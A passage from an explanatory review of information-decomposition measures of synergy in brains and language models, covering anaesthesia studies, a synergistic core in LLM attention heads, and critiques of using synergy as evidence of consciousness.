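Different rules can give very different results. In the drug recordings, Liardi and colleagues measured each person's change in synergy under two rules, MMI and common change in surprisal. When they normalised by simply dividing by the total, the correlations between the two sets of changes were 0.07 for LSD, 0.22 for ketamine and −0.44 for psilocybin. With NuMIT, the correlations rose to between 0.69 and 0.79, although the improvement was statistically significant only for psilocybin. Some disagreement between rules may therefore come from poor normalisation.

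*A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer measure, M-information, that deals with independent signals directly. It subtracts from the TDMI the least information the system could have if each past signal kept its relationship with each future signal. The remainder depends on more than two signals at once. In the paper's tests, a pair of signals that each predict only themselves had almost no M-information, while a Gaussian version of XOR had a lot.

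They also found more M-information in a macaque's brain when it was awake than when it was asleep or anaesthetised. This suggests that brain activity contains joint information beyond self-prediction, although the result comes from one animal and does not test the human synergistic core. The same work includes a version of ΦID based on this measure, which correctly identified the main kind of information in test systems built to contain mostly one kind. Applying this version to the human scans would test the synergistic core more directly.

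Dohnány, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Information Transfer in the Brain Is Synergistic*, used a different rule, which estimates unique information first. They analysed scans of 1,003 people from the Human Connectome Project and measured how much one region's past helps to predict another region's future once the second region's own past is known. More than 99% of this transfer was synergistic, meaning that it depended on the state of the receiving region. Because the method accounts for the receiving region's own past, simple self-prediction cannot explain the result. But the 99% is a share of the transfer, so the transfer itself could still be small. Luppi, Rosas and Mediano are among the authors, so this is not an independent replication.

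### Beyond pairs

The brain study also applied ΦID to only two regions at a time, so it can miss information that exists only in larger groups. Luppi and colleagues list larger groups as future work. The number of parts in a full decomposition grows so fast that it is already impractical with six sources, so researchers usually analyse groups of three or calculate a single summary.

The broadest comparison is *Charting higher-order models of brain function beyond pairwise interactions*, by a separate team (Santoro, Neri and colleagues, 2026). The team calculated ten measures for 100 people from the Human Connectome Project, with each brain divided into 116 regions. The measures included ΦID for pairs of regions, and two methods for groups of three: O-information and partial entropy decomposition, which splits the regions' combined uncertainty into redundant and synergistic parts. The synergy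 measures from all three methods formed one cluster, and the redundancy measures fell into another.

Subtracting redundancy from synergy gave similar brain maps each time, with correlations above 0.8. All the maps ran from sensory and motor regions towards association regions, as in the 2022 study. They correlated positively with the density of many receptors but negatively with four maps of metabolism. The 2022 study found a positive link with aerobic glycolysis, a narrower measure of metabolism, so the two results need not conflict.

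This agreement is the best evidence that the ranking of regions is not an artefact of autocorrelation. O-information and partial entropy decomposition compare regions at the same moment and do not measure how well a signal predicts its own future, so the calculation that turns self-prediction into synergy does not apply to them. However, all three synergy measures were negatively correlated with functional connectivity, so the maps may agree largely because each measure gives low scores to regions whose signals resemble those of many other regions. The participants also came from the same public collection as those in the 2022 study, so this is an independent team's check of the method, not a replication in new people.

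## From the brain's synergistic core to consciousness and AI

The 2022 study scanned only awake people at rest, so it could not compare conscious brains with unconscious ones. Luppi and colleagues suggested that the synergistic core might act as a global workspace, a proposed brain system that gathers information from specialised processes and makes it widely available. Some theories identify consciousness with the activity of such a workspace. Luppi and Mediano's group later tested the proposed link to consciousness in people under anaesthesia and people with brain injuries, and then helped to look for a similar core in language models.

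### The synergistic workspace

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2023), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, proposed that the workspace operates in three stages. Gateway regions gather information from specialised networks, the workspace combines it, and broadcaster regions send the result back out.

They returned to the 100 people from the 2022 study, divided each brain into 454 regions, and treated the synergistic end of the gradient as the workspace. To find gateways and broadcasters, they measured how evenly each region's links spread across eight brain networks:

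P = 1 − Σ (share of the region's link strength that goes to each network)²

P is 0 if all of a region's links go to one network and 0.875 if they are divided equally among eight. A workspace region is a gateway if its synergy links rank higher on P than its redundancy links, and a broadcaster if they rank lower. Most gateways were in the default mode network. Most broadcasters were in the fronto-parietal network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, where workspace theorists already expected to find them.

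This sorting may rest on very small differences. If every pair of regions had the same synergy, every region would have almost the same P for synergy, and the synergy values in the 2022 data were close to uniform. One reviewer could not tell what the synergy matrix looked like "other than 'flat'", and the researchers responded by changing the colour scale.

To study consciousness, Luppi and colleagues used scans of 15 volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, and of 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury. They measured ΦR, the revised measure of integrated information, rather than persistent synergy. They counted a change only if it appeared in all three comparisons: patients against awake volunteers, anaesthesia against wakefulness beforehand, and anaesthesia against recovery.

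The links that weakened in all three comparisons joined regions of the default mode network, all of them gateways. Some links involving broadcasters strengthened, but these increases did not hold up under other analysis choices. With the older measure, whole-minus-sum Φ, the only changes common to all three comparisons were increases. Luppi and colleagues took the success of ΦR as evidence for the measure, which is partly circular because the same fall in ΦR then supports both the measure and the theory.

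The journal eLife published the reviews and replies with the 2024 revision of the paper by Luppi, Mediano and colleagues. One reviewer doubted that fMRI, which reduces the activity of millions of neurons to one signal, works at the right scale for studying information processing. The reviewer also objected to treating synergy and ΦR as if they caused consciousness. The researchers replied that they do not claim either measure causes consciousness or is identical to it, and that they use both only as large-scale indicators.

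The same reviewer asked for a worked example with continuous signals. The researchers described two linked signals in which a stronger link raises synergy and more shared noise raises redundancy. The example shows that influence can increase synergy, but it does not answer Varley's objection that synergy can arise without influence.

A second reviewer pointed out that a "core" suggests many regions working together, whereas the method examines pairs. The researchers answered that each calculation involves four variables (two regions at two times) and that their statistical test detects connected groups of links. However, the measure is still pairwise and doesn't capture the information that larger groups carry jointly. The reviewer also noted that "gateway" and "broadcaster" imply a direction of flow, which the measures cannot detect, and this objection still applied after the revision.

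### Anaesthesia in four species

*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. Average ΦR fell with every combination of species and drug except mice given medetomidine with isoflurane. When the researchers measured ΦR between groups of three regions instead of single regions, it fell in those mice as well. In people, ΦR rose again on waking.

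The most direct evidence comes from two macaques under continuous propofol. Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus restored signs of arousal and raised ΦR. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus in one animal did not wake it. A strong current there had no detectable effect on ΦR, but a weak one raised it slightly, so ΦR can rise without waking the animal.

Across these macaque scans, a model using four information measures explained 57% of the variation in arousal. ΦR accounted for 51% of that, or about 29% of the total variation. Significant decreases in ΦR were most common in visual and somatomotor cortex, which are at the redundant end of the 2022 gradient. ΦR also fell in association cortex, but the decrease was not specific to the synergistic core.

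ΦR avoids the problem that Varley found with synergy, because it is zero for independent signals. However, it can still be positive, and can fall, when the signals do not interact. In the earlier model of two signals that share some input without influencing each other, whole-minus-sum Φ is zero, so ΦR equals the persistent redundancy. With an autocorrelation of 0.96, reducing the correlation between the inputs from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts ΦR from 0.043 to 0.019 nats.

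In anaesthetised marmosets, whole-minus-sum Φ rose while ΦR fell, so persistent redundancy must have fallen by more than ΦR did. The reported loss of integration therefore depends on the redundancy term, which MMI defines.

Lost correlation is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers added functional connectivity to their model of macaque arousal, ΦR still accounted for 46% of the explained variation, compared with 15% for functional connectivity. The model did not include autocorrelation, which also affects ΦR.

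Both studies also infer unconsciousness mainly from unresponsiveness, but an unresponsive person can still be conscious. In the workspace paper, Luppi and colleagues cite reports of dreaming in up to 27% of cases of anaesthesia.

### A similar core in language models

Researchers had already studied synergy in small artificial networks. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* cites work from 2024 in which synergy grew as networks learned more varied tasks. Tasks that required combining inputs depended on the more synergistic neurons.

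Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, including Luppi and Mediano, applied the method of the 2022 brain study to large language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Some models also have sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which handle each token.

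The researchers gave the models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to imagining people who live underwater. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At each token, the researchers recorded the magnitude of every head's output vector. In one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they measured experts instead of heads. They used the resulting series in place of the fMRI signals and applied ΦID to place the heads or experts on a redundancy-to-synergy gradient, as in the brain study.

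In Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, the middle layers ranked relatively high in synergy, and the early and late layers ranked relatively high in redundancy. To see whether training produces this pattern, the researchers examined versions of another model, Pythia-1B, saved at different stages of training. The middle-layer peak in synergy was absent at first and formed gradually.

The paper's methods section gives Williams and Beer's redundancy rule, but *Claims of emergence*, by Riedl and Rosas, describes the study as using MMI. Varley's objection applies to both rules, because both give his two independent oscillators 1 bit of synergy.

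Self-prediction is a concern in language models because consecutive tokens draw on nearly the same preceding text. In a standard model, a head's output for one token goes to later layers and can affect the same head at the next step only through the choice of the next token. If the size of a head's output predicts its size at the next step, the shared text is therefore a likelier reason than any lasting interaction. The missing peak in the untrained model does not rule out this explanation, because training could change how steady these outputs are. Shifting the series relative to each other in time, as Varley did with brain signals, would help test it.

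The study also includes interventions, for which the estimator matters in a different way:

| Result | Type of evidence | What ΦID contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy peaks in middle layers | Recorded activity | The result itself |
| The peak forms during training | Recorded activity | The result itself |
| Switching off synergistic heads or experts changes the output more | Intervention | The choice of units |
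| Noise in synergistic heads or experts harms mathematics more | Intervention | The choice of units |
| Training synergistic heads helps more under reinforcement learning | Intervention | The choice of heads |

In the noise test, the researchers added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to redundant heads.

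For the training test, they updated only half the heads in a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times. Under supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers, the three versions did not differ significantly in performance. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, updating the synergistic half worked best, by about 1.4 standard deviations over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. These are large effects, but five runs give only a rough estimate of their size.

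The interventions show that the selected heads matter, even if one doubts ΦID, but they don't show that the heads matter because they are synergistic. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so middle layers may just matter more for mathematics. Comparing high-synergy and low-synergy heads within the same layers would separate the two explanations.

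Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call synergistic processing "a fundamental property of intelligence." They mention consciousness only in connection with brains and do not claim that language models are conscious.

### Synergy as a test of emergence and consciousness

Riedl and Rosas propose something different, that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. AI researchers often call an ability emergent when a system seems to do more than its parts, but they rarely define the term in a testable way. Riedl and Rosas apply their criterion to parts of a model, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI.

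In one of their examples, ten AI agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total is too high or too low. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination. To succeed, the agents needed different roles and a shared goal.

The proposal is useful because it turns a vague claim into one that can be disproved. But it shares the estimator's problems, since Varley's oscillators would pass a simple test for positive synergy unless researchers also followed the paper's guidelines on autocorrelation. Riedl and Rosas accept that theory does not determine the choice of parts, time step or redundancy rule, and that synergy in recorded activity does not establish a causal mechanism.

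Few researchers have proposed synergy as an indicator of consciousness in AI. The clearest proposal is Tallam's *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026), which suggests that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts jointly carry information about the system itself that no part carries alone. The formal condition is positive synergy about the system's own future state. Tallam leaves open whether language models are conscious, but predicts that disturbing their middle layers will disrupt their reports about themselves more than their performance on tasks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not measure self-reports, so their results do not test this prediction.

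Tallam excludes a simple XOR gate because it processes only outside inputs. But if the gate's output is fed back as one of its next inputs, the system has synergy about its own future and meets the formal condition. Tallam acknowledges the risk of false positives, such as a complex thermostat with feedback, and answers that the prediction must concern the system's "integrated" future state. The matching coins also meet that requirement, because the only information that persists in them is joint.

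Tallam's paper also misreports some of its evidence. It credits the 2022 brain study with a finding about anaesthesia, although everyone in that study was awake. It also reports that reinforcement learning increases synergy more than supervised training does, but the language-model study found that reinforcement learning worked better when it updated the synergistic heads.

Broader assessments give synergy a smaller role. The widely used 2023 list of indicators by Butlin, Long and colleagues includes features such as a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts to specialised modules, but no measure of synergy. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) note in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that such lists are based on the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, a view called computational functionalism.

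Their own framework sorts theories by which level is decisive for consciousness: behaviour, computation, causal structure, the organism, or the organism and its environment. They use the language-model core as an example of overlap between features linked to consciousness and features that make AI capable. Rosas and Murray Shanahan worked on both papers. In their illustrative assessments, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn against reading this as an empirical range.

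### From a shared pattern to consciousness

The argument that language models may be conscious because they, like conscious brains, have a synergistic core relies on two different measures. The anaesthesia studies found a fall in ΦR, while the language-model study measured the redundancy-to-synergy gradient. The anaesthesia studies did not test whether this gradient disappears in unconscious people. If it persists under anaesthesia, its presence cannot show that a system is conscious at a given moment, though it might still indicate that the system is capable of consciousness.

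Even if the pattern matched consciousness perfectly in brains, that would not show that the pattern is sufficient for consciousness. The brains in these studies all belong to living mammals, which all have living cells, bodies and continuous feedback between brain regions. Any of these might also be necessary.

Synergy alone is not sufficient for consciousness on any ordinary view, because very simple systems have it. For example, a parity check, which extends XOR from two random bits to any number, is purely synergistic.

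Random Boolean networks, whose units switch on or off by randomly chosen rules, have synergy without any design. A unit with two inputs can follow 16 possible rules, and ten of them depend on both inputs. If the inputs behave like independent fair coins, all ten rules produce synergy under MMI: 1 bit for XOR and its opposite, and 0.5 bits for each of the other eight. A defender can fairly reply that the core is an organised pattern rather than mere synergy, but the argument then depends on how the units are arranged, and no one has shown that this arrangement is special to conscious systems.

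The choice of units can also create or remove synergy. In the matching-coins system, treating each coin as a unit gives 1 bit of persistent synergy. If the same system is instead described by the first coin and a variable that records whether the coins match, the synergy is zero, because that variable's current value perfectly predicts its next one. For a language model, the units could be neurons, heads, experts or layers, and reducing each head's output to its magnitude discards most of its information. The time step is also a choice. One token counts as one step whether it takes a millisecond or a day to produce.

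In its full form, integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is identical to a physical system's causal structure, so it depends on the hardware and not on the statistics of the program's activity. Proponents therefore expect conventional computers to have very little consciousness, whatever software they run. "Weak" IIT treats statistical measures such as ΦR as possible correlates of consciousness, without claiming that they are identical to it. The workspace paper takes this approach. Its ΦR comes from an early version of the theory and is calculated only for pairs of regions. A high ΦR in a language model would therefore provide almost no evidence about consciousness under full IIT, and under weak IIT it would matter only if the correlation found in brains also held in machines.

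There is still a reasonable case for counting the pattern as some evidence of consciousness. Suppose computational functionalism is true and consciousness requires a workspace that combines information from many sources. A conscious model should then have units that do this, and damaging them should impair its reasoning. The language-model results fit that prediction, and the pattern was absent before training, so it was not guaranteed. In brains, a related measure falls under several drugs and rises again on waking. But the model study did not look for gateways or broadcasters, so it tested only part of the workspace idea.

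The strength of this evidence depends on how often unconscious systems would show the same pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 5% probability that a model is conscious and expects 90% of conscious models to have a synergistic core. If 70% of unconscious models would also have one, finding it raises the probability to only 6.3%, compared with 32% if 10% of them would. The first case seems closer to the truth, because the pattern appeared in every trained model family that the researchers examined, including small models, and training for capability could produce it with or without consciousness.
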